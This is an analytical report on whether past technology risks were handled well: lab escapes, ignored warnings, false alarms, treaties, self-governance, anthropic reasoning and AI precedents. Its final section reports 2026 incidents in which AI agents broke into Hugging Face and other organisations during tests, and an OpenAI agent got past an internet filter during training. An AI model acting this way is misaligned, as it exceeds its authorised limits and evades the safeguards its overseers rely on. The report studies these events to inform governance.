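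The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. The Beijing escape infected nine people and killed a researcher's mother. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from faulty drains at a British research site and infected cattle on nearby farms. In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used out-of-date disinfectant, and more than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

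The most serious escape may have been an influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977. Influenza normally changes from year to year, but this strain was almost identical to viruses from about 1950, which suggests it had been stored frozen. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals.

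Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2023) searched journals and news reports for the years 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 reports of germs escaping. These figures must be too low, because no international rule requires laboratories to report such accidents, whereas states must report on air crashes. Nobody has a reliable count of how many laboratories handle dangerous germs or for how long, so the accidents also can't be turned into a rate like the one for reactors.

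Most laboratory escapes infected few people, because the germs spread poorly or doctors contained them. Accidents have happened even though laboratory workers have an obvious interest in safety, since they are usually the first to fall ill. That interest protects everyone else less, because a laboratory that spends less on drains or disinfectant keeps all the savings, while the harm from an outbreak could fall on people across the world.

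## Surveys of many past cases

Anyone can argue for or against the confidence claim by choosing among famous cases such as leaded petrol and the ozone layer. Several researchers have instead collected cases by a stated method to learn why people ignore warnings, how often they overreact, or what makes restraint work. Their findings depend heavily on how they chose their cases.

### Warnings that people ignored

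The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published *Late lessons from early warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. Its 34 case studies include asbestos, leaded petrol, mercury, mad cow disease and overfishing. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the second volume, David Gee reviews the cases and describes the delay between warning and action as "decades-long". Governments took more than 40 years of research and debate, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to act on what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

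Gee lists seven barriers to earlier action:

- companies that feared losing money resisted, with help from some scientists and politicians;
- people misunderstood the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious danger before they have full proof;
- living systems are complex, so causes were hard to untangle;
- scientists demanded stronger evidence than officials needed for a sensible decision;
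- prices left out the harm that products did to other people, and analysts did not properly compare the costs of acting and waiting;
- politicians and investors thought only about the short term;
- authorities rarely involved the public, who might have counterbalanced the companies.

Profit accounts for much of the first barrier. Two other contributors, Le Menestrel and Rode, found that companies in virtually all the cases believed they would make more money by carrying on. Governments also spent little on calculating the risks of new products. Over two decades, the European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying possible hazards.

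Authorities moved faster on the drug diethylstilboestrol, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. They regulated each promptly after doctors or victims had identified just four to seven people with very rare cancers or, for DBCP, low sperm counts. A handful of cases can be convincing if the disease is rare enough. Suppose a cancer normally strikes one person in a million each year. Among 1,000 factory workers, the expected number of cases in ten years would be 0.01, and the chance of four or more would be less than one in a billion. Four extra deaths from heart disease would attract no attention, because heart disease deaths vary by more than that between factories. Even in these three cases, authorities acted only after people had fallen ill.

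Gee counts five of the 34 cases as precautionary action: European restrictions on hormones in cattle feed, on antibiotics that make farm animals grow faster and on genetically modified crops, and French bans on a toxic boat paint and an insecticide. The restrictions on genetically modified crops may be partly a false positive, because the US National Academies found in 2016 that approved genetically modified crops appeared to be as safe to eat as ordinary ones.

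### Warnings that proved false

Critics of the precautionary principle complain that authorities too often act on warnings that turn out to be wrong. While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples but found none of the replies suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called false positives, mostly from a handful of publications.

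They accepted a case only if authorities had taken formal measures, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Classification | Number of the 88 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Unresolved | About a third | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
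| Alarm that led to no regulation | Most of the rest, together with the next two rows | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were all American. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin because officials believed the sweetener caused cancer in people. The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case Southern corn leaf blight returned, which it did not. The fourth was the 1976 swine flu programme. Only saccharin and irradiation involved a suspected danger from a product or technology.

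The swine flu case shows why a false positive is not necessarily a bad decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and one of them died. Every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone, and 40 million Americans received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

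An influenza pandemic in 1968 cost the United States $3.9 billion. Spending $135 million on a vaccine that could prevent an equal loss would be worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5%. Buying the vaccine was therefore reasonable even if an epidemic was unlikely, but injecting it straight away was harder to justify. One adviser suggested storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but according to the minutes the committee never properly discussed this. A few members who talked about it during a break thought that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began.

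Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". But critics of precaution object both to regulating risks that don't exist and to regulating small risks excessively, and the definition of a false positive covers only the first. One critic, for example, argued that fear of nuclear accidents had stopped the construction of American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that reactor accidents and nuclear waste are real dangers, that high costs did more than fear to stop construction, and that there was no formal ban. They are probably right about the costs, although they wrongly state that the Rasmussen report ignored human error. But if fear did lead people to burn more coal, it probably caused many deaths, and this definition still wouldn't count it as a false positive, because the dangers of nuclear power are real.

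In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a different objection to the count, which Hansen and his colleagues had first published that year. He welcomed their attempt to test the precautionary principle but argued that their criteria labelled some highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. They had also counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

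Cox's objection applies to some cases more than others. Researchers had measured the damage acid rain did to forests, for instance, though it was confined to a few sensitive ones and many people had feared much more. The unresolved cases matter at least as much, because if all of them proved to be false alarms that authorities had acted on, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to about 33 of the 88. Some may prove to be false alarms, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more.

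### What both lists leave out

Neither collection can tell us how often societies respond well to warnings. Suppose that scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 300 concern real hazards, and authorities respond as follows:

| | Authorities act in time | Authorities do not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 240 | 60 |
| No hazard | 70 | 630 |

In this invented example, authorities respond correctly to 870 warnings, including 240 of the 300 about real hazards. A researcher looking for ignored warnings would still find 60, more than enough to fill two volumes. The same researcher could have written the same two volumes if authorities had acted on only 30 of the 300 real hazards.

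*Late lessons* takes most of its cases from the 60 false negatives in the top right of the table. Hansen and Tickner looked for false positives, in the bottom left, but only among cases that somebody had already complained about. The 29 late responses in *Late lessons* and the four false positives Hansen and Tickner found therefore don't show that authorities ignore real hazards seven times as often as they regulate imaginary ones. In the example, false positives outnumber false negatives 70 to 60.

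Collections like these are especially likely to miss the 240 successes, because when authorities keep a dangerous product off the market, there are no victims to write about. The 630 false alarms that nobody acted on are also easy to forget. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list scientists' warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out and then follow every one, which none of the studies discussed here did.

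The ignored warnings show that a shared interest in safety is sometimes not enough, and the barriers that recur among them suggest why. But studying only failures may make a barrier seem more important than it was. If companies also resisted most of the regulations that succeeded, their resistance can't by itself explain the failures.

### Which treaties work

Studies of treaties come closer to a fair sample, because researchers can look for every evaluation of a treaty, whatever the evaluation found. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) did this for quantitative studies. The search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, according to Steven Hoffman's account, published by Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically. According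 to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Of the treaties in six areas, only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security did not make measurable progress. The team also compared four design features that governments can choose, and only enforcement seemed likely to make treaties work better.

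A treaty can do some good without producing a measurable effect. If one environmental treaty in ten halves the harm it deals with and the other nine do nothing, the average reduction is only 5%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The poor average for environmental treaties is therefore compatible with the success of the Montreal Protocol. Researchers who compare members with non-members will also underestimate the effect of a treaty that changes behaviour in both groups. But governments tend to join treaties they would find easy to obey, which makes treaties look more effective than they are.

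The finding on enforcement agrees with Scott Barrett's argument about ozone and climate. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already planned the comparison, so the finding is unlikely to come from searching the data for a pattern. But nobody assigned enforcement to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties only where they already intend to comply, as they often do in trade, where each country gains from its partners' compliance and can retaliate if they cheat. If so, adding penalties to a human rights treaty might achieve less than the comparison suggests.

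Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen had earlier proposed three conditions that treaties with social aims need to succeed: the people who must act have an incentive to do so, institutions reward compliance or punish violations, and well-funded groups campaign for the treaty. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses these conditions to explain the failure of a voluntary code meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses whom poor countries needed. Four years after the code was adopted, most experts and officials interviewed in four rich countries said it had not significantly changed policy. If all three conditions are necessary, a shared interest in avoiding harm is not enough, because it meets at most the first.

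### Restraint without a treaty

Scientists and companies sometimes restrain themselves before governments make them. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases in which they worked together, with little government involvement, to reduce a danger to others. Loke searched the internet and the literature, asked colleagues for suggestions, and spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads. Six seemed similar enough to AI development, and well enough documented, to study further.

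| Effort | Result, according to Loke |
|---|---|
| Physicists withhold nuclear research from Germany, 1939–40 | One of the two most successful |
| Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975 | One of the two most successful |
| DNA manufacturers screen orders and customers, 2004–12 | Companies agreed on standards |
| Biology journals restrict dangerous papers, 2001–11 | Low to moderate success |
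| Synthetic biology conferences discuss safety, 2006 | Unsuccessful |
| Nanotechnology companies try to govern themselves, 2004–07 | Unsuccessful |

Loke suggests five conditions that make such efforts more likely: the danger is easy to see, the government may step in if nobody else acts, the field is small, respected scientists support the effort, and gatekeepers such as journals or large customers support it too. DNA manufacturers met several of these conditions. Four companies controlled 80% of the market, and pharmaceutical companies that bought from them pressed them to screen orders. The American government later published its own guidance, which was weaker than the companies' standards.

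These conditions are plausible, but six cases can't establish them. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so many different explanations would fit six cases equally well. Four of the six come from biology. Loke also studied only fields in which somebody tried to organise restraint, so we learn little about why nobody tries in others. Loke warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere, and noted that physicists in 1939 faced no threat of regulation.

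The last point matters to whether past technologies justify confidence, because in most of the other cases something besides concern for the common good pushed people towards restraint. Asilomar's participants feared regulation by outsiders, and DNA manufacturers could lose important customers.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined three technologies that people held back from despite strong reasons to pursue them: nuclear power, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit global warming, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. People gave up or delayed benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. An analysis of his findings attributes this restraint mainly to social norms, especially where regulators could enforce them. For example, a company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical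 ethics might lose its standing with doctors and even go out of business.

The incentives may have been weaker than those sums suggest. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would go to people who breathe cleaner air, and a company can't charge them for it. According to the analysis, this is the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show resistance to temptation. Makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, could keep the profits.

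The restraint was not always wise. Regulators take the blame when they approve something dangerous but get little credit when they approve something useful, so they have more reason to prevent harm than to allow benefits. Restraint can also sustain itself. Opponents of reflecting sunlight say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have blocked even small experiments that might show whether it is. Norms can also change quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on studying the idea, the number of papers about it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

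### Rules that people accept

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, examines four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people had already suggested governing AI the way governments or scientists had governed them, but he also wanted varied examples. He judges the control of nuclear technology and the internet mostly successful, is positive about the early handling of genetic engineering, and treats encryption as a warning.

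In the 1970s the US National Security Agency feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and stop it from reading foreign messages. It tried to stop research funding and threatened to apply arms export laws to a scientific meeting, which angered scientists and Congress. In 1979 it consulted universities instead, and they agreed to limited security reviews. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption and felt shut out of decisions. The National Academies published a critical report in 1996, and the government abandoned most export controls within a few years.

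The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but people determined to get it still could. The controls also harmed security, because programmers built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards. In 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio system that emergency services use. Supporters of the controls claimed to protect the public from foreign enemies, and opponents claimed to protect it from criminals and spies, so appealing to the common good could not settle the dispute.

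Genetic engineering shows how agreement can weaken over time. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium before Asilomar. In 2015 scientists called for a similar pause on editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit, but three years later a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the experiment and not stopped it. A Chinese court sent the scientist who ran it to prison for three years. Leading scientists still disagreed about whether a moratorium would help.

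Vermeer draws three lessons: people need to agree on what a technology is for and how to use it, governments can control physical things more easily than knowledge, and public and private organisations have to work together. He suggests that nuclear-style international controls could work for dangerous AI if it requires expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor, but that if many people can obtain it, it might need an approach more like the one used for genetic engineering.

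The internet is a weak example of successful risk control. Vermeer defines failure as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls, so a technology with few controls is unlikely to count as a failure. He praises the internet mainly for the innovation it allowed and acknowledges that different early decisions might have made censorship harder.

### Acting decades ahead

People sometimes have to prepare for a danger long before they can test their solutions against it. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 leads from internet searches, friends, colleagues and people who responded to a reward offer. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. He gave the most weight to how many years ahead people acted, then to how little feedback they had while developing a solution. He found no clear example of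 people working on a severe, complex problem decades ahead without feedback, wider scientific concern or experience of similar problems.

| Case | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Szilárd's work on nuclear secrecy | 7.24 |
| Warnings about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book predicting mass famine | 5.99 |
| Year 2000 bug | 5.76 |
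| Asilomar conference | 5.70 |
| Clair Patterson's work on lead | 3.74 |

A high score does not mean that people prevented a disaster, or even that they were right. *The Population Bomb* scores higher than Asilomar although its main predictions failed. Patterson scores low because lead was already poisoning people when he started, but he did far more good. The order of the cases is also very uncertain, since for more than half of them Korzekwa's upper estimate was higher than his best guess for Szilárd.

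Researchers can also make mistakes when they spend half an hour on each case. AI Impacts dates the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria to more than 20 years after Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945, but doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the 1940s. Fleming's warning was useful but much less far-sighted than the score indicates.

Korzekwa found that people had more feedback than he expected. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier storms, and the Swiss could prepare their mountain defences by watching other countries fight. He suggests that either feedback is common, and people preparing for advanced AI will have it too, or AI is unusual in offering so little. His search may also have missed cases without feedback, since people who prepare without it may achieve little that anyone remembers.

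The survey gives some support to Rohin Shah's hope that people will learn from small failures. But people don't always use the feedback they have. New Orleans flooded in 2005 despite the lessons of earlier hurricanes.

### Where the studies disagree

These studies credit different things for success, and some of their advice conflicts.

| Success factor | Support | Disagreement or limit |
|---|---|---|
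| Penalties, or a threat of regulation | Poirier and Hoffman on treaties, Loke on self-governance | Vermeer: encryption controls failed once people no longer accepted them |
| Shared norms | Vermeer, and Heninger on technologies people gave up | The voluntary code on recruiting health workers changed little |
| Cooperation with industry | Vermeer | European Environment Agency: companies delayed action and influenced research |
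| A small field led by respected experts | Loke | European Environment Agency: the wider public should take part |
| Acting before the danger is obvious | European Environment Agency | Loke: people restrain themselves mainly when a danger is easy to see |

The disagreement about penalties and norms is partly about timing. Hoffman and his colleagues found that successful treaties work through social pressure and changing norms rather than slow legal processes, even though enforcement is the design feature most likely to help. A norm can lead most people to cooperate, and a penalty removes the advantage for the few who would otherwise gain by breaking it. The voluntary code lacked penalties, and the encryption controls had lost the support of the people expected to obey them.

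Whether a government should work closely with industry depends on what companies stand to gain. Banks wanted strong encryption because it protected them and their customers, so excluding banks made policy worse. The makers of leaded petrol profited from the hazard, so they were the wrong people to run the research. Vermeer's advice is better suited to cases like encryption, and the European Environment Agency's to cases like leaded petrol. A government may not know which kind of case it faces until it has independent research.

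A small group can agree quickly, but it may ignore dangers that its members don't want to discuss, as Asilomar's organisers did when they left out biological weapons. Involving the public brings in people who bear the risk and don't share the experts' interests. Heninger's cases suggest that public opposition can stop a technology but is hard to predict or direct. After Chernobyl, many people wanted to abandon nuclear power rather than build safer reactors.

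The disagreement about timing is the hardest to resolve. Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, changing it is expensive. The agency's advice to act early makes sense because waiting did so much harm in its cases, but Loke's cases suggest that few people will take that advice until something frightens them.

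## How far past cases can predict new ones

Even a complete list of past warnings would not settle how the next one will turn out. Anyone who predicts from the list assumes that it is a fair sample of what could have happened, that the causes of past successes still operate, and that the new case resembles the old ones.

### Histories that nobody survives to study

A disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes very deadly events look rarer than they are. The "shadow" covers the possible histories that would have left no observers alive today.

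In their example, a volcanic eruption big enough to threaten humanity has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets like the Earth, 50 have an eruption, and people survive on five of those. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, and only five of them (9%) have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

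The gap depends on how deadly the event is.

| Chance of surviving the event | Inhabited planets with the event in their past | True chance (50%) compared with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 times as high |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 50 times |

Ćirković and colleagues thought people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that nobody could survive. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who found that the RHIC safety case wrongly relied on such an estimate, gave an extreme example in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, people would find that their planet had lasted that long even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 1,000 years.

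The main published objection is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. Somebody who already knows the risk can use it to calculate how many past eruptions to expect. But somebody who sees few eruptions and wants to work out the risk must also consider how unlikely people would have been to survive a high risk for so long.

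Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods of a million years each, and people again have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The geologists want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the risk is one in two | Probability if the risk is one in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower risk, by 280 to 1 |
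| Given survival, there was one eruption | 39% | 10% | Higher risk, by 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | Lower risk, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and his co-authors. The first row outweighs it, and the overall result is the same as if nobody's life had depended on the eruptions. Thomas therefore thinks the historical record is a fair guide.

Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She would have seen any fatal eruption, so she can take the Earth's long survival as evidence that the risk is low. A person on Earth who knows the same facts about volcanoes should draw the same conclusion. The most disputed step is Thomas's assumption that people should trust known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. He expects disagreement, but argues that without this assumption, ordinary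 reasoning about a coin toss would depend on the toss's distant effects on the population.

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, suggests that many people who argue about survival really disagree about how sure to be of the risk beforehand. In one example, every guest at a dinner must fire a revolver at his own head. If each gun is either fully loaded or empty, a guest who survives learns that his gun is empty. If every gun has bullets in half its chambers, he learns nothing about how dangerous it is. Similarly, someone who put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year in 1962 could have been fairly sure of that figure or very unsure. Dynomight calculates that 62 years without a nuclear war lower the estimate to 0.64% for the unsure person but only to 0.99% for the sure one.

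Near misses during the Cold War can make the absence of nuclear war look improbably lucky. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a conversation in which one speaker had estimated that several Cold War incidents each had a 25% chance of leading to war. At those odds, the chance of getting through ten incidents without war would be only 6%. The essay suggests observer selection as an explanation, meaning that only people whose world survived can look back on its history. The other speaker thought the estimates might simply be wrong. Pavel Podvig's research supports that view, since he found that several of the famous Soviet alarms did not come close to causing a launch.

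Thomas's argument is persuasive, but the dispute hardly matters for most technologies in this report. Leaded petrol and reactor accidents never threatened to kill everyone, so there are hardly any histories that nobody survived to record. The larger weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short. Thomas discusses an estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the risk of natural extinction is one in 100 million a year than if it is one in 14,000. No technology that is a few decades old can provide comparable evidence.

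### Success that depended on worried people

Many of the people who reduced past risks were not confident that others would do so. Leó Szilárd expected other people to act too late, and the Natural Resources Defense Council went to court because the EPA was not acting on CFCs. If they had trusted someone else to handle the danger, they would have had less reason to act. Widespread confidence could therefore remove one of the causes of the successes that people cite to justify it.

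The usual reply is that such people come forward anyway once a risk becomes visible. Whether anyone does depends partly on how many people can see the danger. In the table below, each specialist decides independently whether to raise the alarm, and general confidence lowers each one's chance of doing so from 20% to 5%.

| Specialists who can see the danger | Chance of an alarm at 20% each | Chance of an alarm at 5% each |
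|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Confidence does almost no harm when there are 100 specialists, but it removes most of the protection when there are only three. Real specialists also influence one another, so many of them can stay silent at once if their field considers a danger absurd. The first warning about mirror life, for example, came 32 years before anyone published a detailed analysis.

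People may also notice a risk only because somebody was already worried about it. Scientists noticed the illegal CFC-11 emissions, for example, because they were still monitoring the air. And worried people don't always win, as the critics of leaded petrol found in 1925. The reply is therefore more convincing about whether people will notice a danger than about whether they will act on it.

### Choosing which cases to count

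Forecasting from history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. Suppose researchers are warning about a technology they helped create while companies are already selling it. One sensible reference class is research that scientists themselves considered dangerous, such as the work on fission, recombinant DNA and mirror life. In each of those cases, many scientists held back within a few years. Another reference class is hazardous products that were already very profitable, such as leaded petrol, asbestos and fossil fuels, where effective action took decades.

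The new technology belongs in both classes, and more data about the old cases won't settle how much weight to give each, so the forecaster has to use judgment. If the chance of success is 80% based on the first class and 20% based on the second, a forecaster who gives the first class three times as much weight arrives at 65%, while one who reverses the weights arrives at 35%.

Counting only the past cases that match most closely leaves too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would succeed about 5% of the time.

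### AI as electricity or as the bomb

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity, computers and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and spreading those products through society. Methods may improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other two stages to take decades. After Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, nearly 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

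Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this make people cautious, and that regulators can step in as new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that interrupt trading.

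This is a case for gradual correction, not for confidence that the common good will get risks calculated and mitigated. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and want governments to make society more resilient to shocks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they never meant to trivialise the task of adapting, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Choosing the wrong reference class can therefore do harm whether it leads people to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

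*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that anyone who uses the past to play down the risks of AI is on "shaky ground", because AI progresses exponentially and unpredictably. In response to Rohin Shah's hope that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, they say that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system might fail. They compare waiting for trouble to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Even a gradual transition, they add, might take only ten or twenty years, and the safety work may take longer.

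They also respond to the common claim that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that people are already putting huge resources into AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

If the past is a poor guide to AI, however, pessimists can't rely on it either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy apply this objection only to the sceptics, but they also rely on a past trend when they expect exponential progress to continue. Their argument gives good reason to be very uncertain, which can justify preparing for a severe harm, but the argument can't show that the harm is likely.

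Nuclear weapons are the main alternative to electricity as a precedent for AI. All 43 works that Hatz reviewed draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI, but critics have listed many reasons to doubt the comparison. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are one kind of military device, AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the research, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even scholars who use the comparison tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race.

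Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful without being close. For example, Toby Ord found that ideas leaked from the Manhattan Project despite its exceptional security. He concluded that a team that postponed safety research until it had almost built powerful AI would have little time for it, because rivals would be close behind. This lesson applies if secrets leak and rivals compete, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. Another work in the review combined features of nuclear arms races and patent races in a model, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

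The review can't show how often nuclear precedents mislead people, because Hatz included only works that used them to make recommendations. But it suggests that history is less useful for calculating odds than for checking whether a particular cause of past failure, such as secrecy or a profitable hazard, is present in a new case. People can check this even when they disagree about which past case the new one most resembles.

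### The warnings of 2026

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser predicted that elites would probably take safety measures if visible signals came before human-level AI. Such a signal came in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

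OpenAI responded by pausing part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

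These pauses support Muehlhauser's prediction, but the measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

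These events support both sides of the debate about precedents. Developers noticed failures and changed course before a catastrophe, as people who expect gradual correction would predict. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and these agents broke into other people's systems during testing, which slow adoption by customers does not prevent.

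Rules changed less than company practice did. New York had completed its RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, by April (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), so the law was not a response to the July attack. It takes effect in January 2027. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation.

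In February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the competitive motive that James Miller described. Anthropic still paused some training that summer, which suggests that companies will accept a short delay after an accident of their own. A harder test of Muehlhauser's prediction would be a pause long enough for a rival to overtake the company. OpenAI's September pause came closest to this, because the company set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
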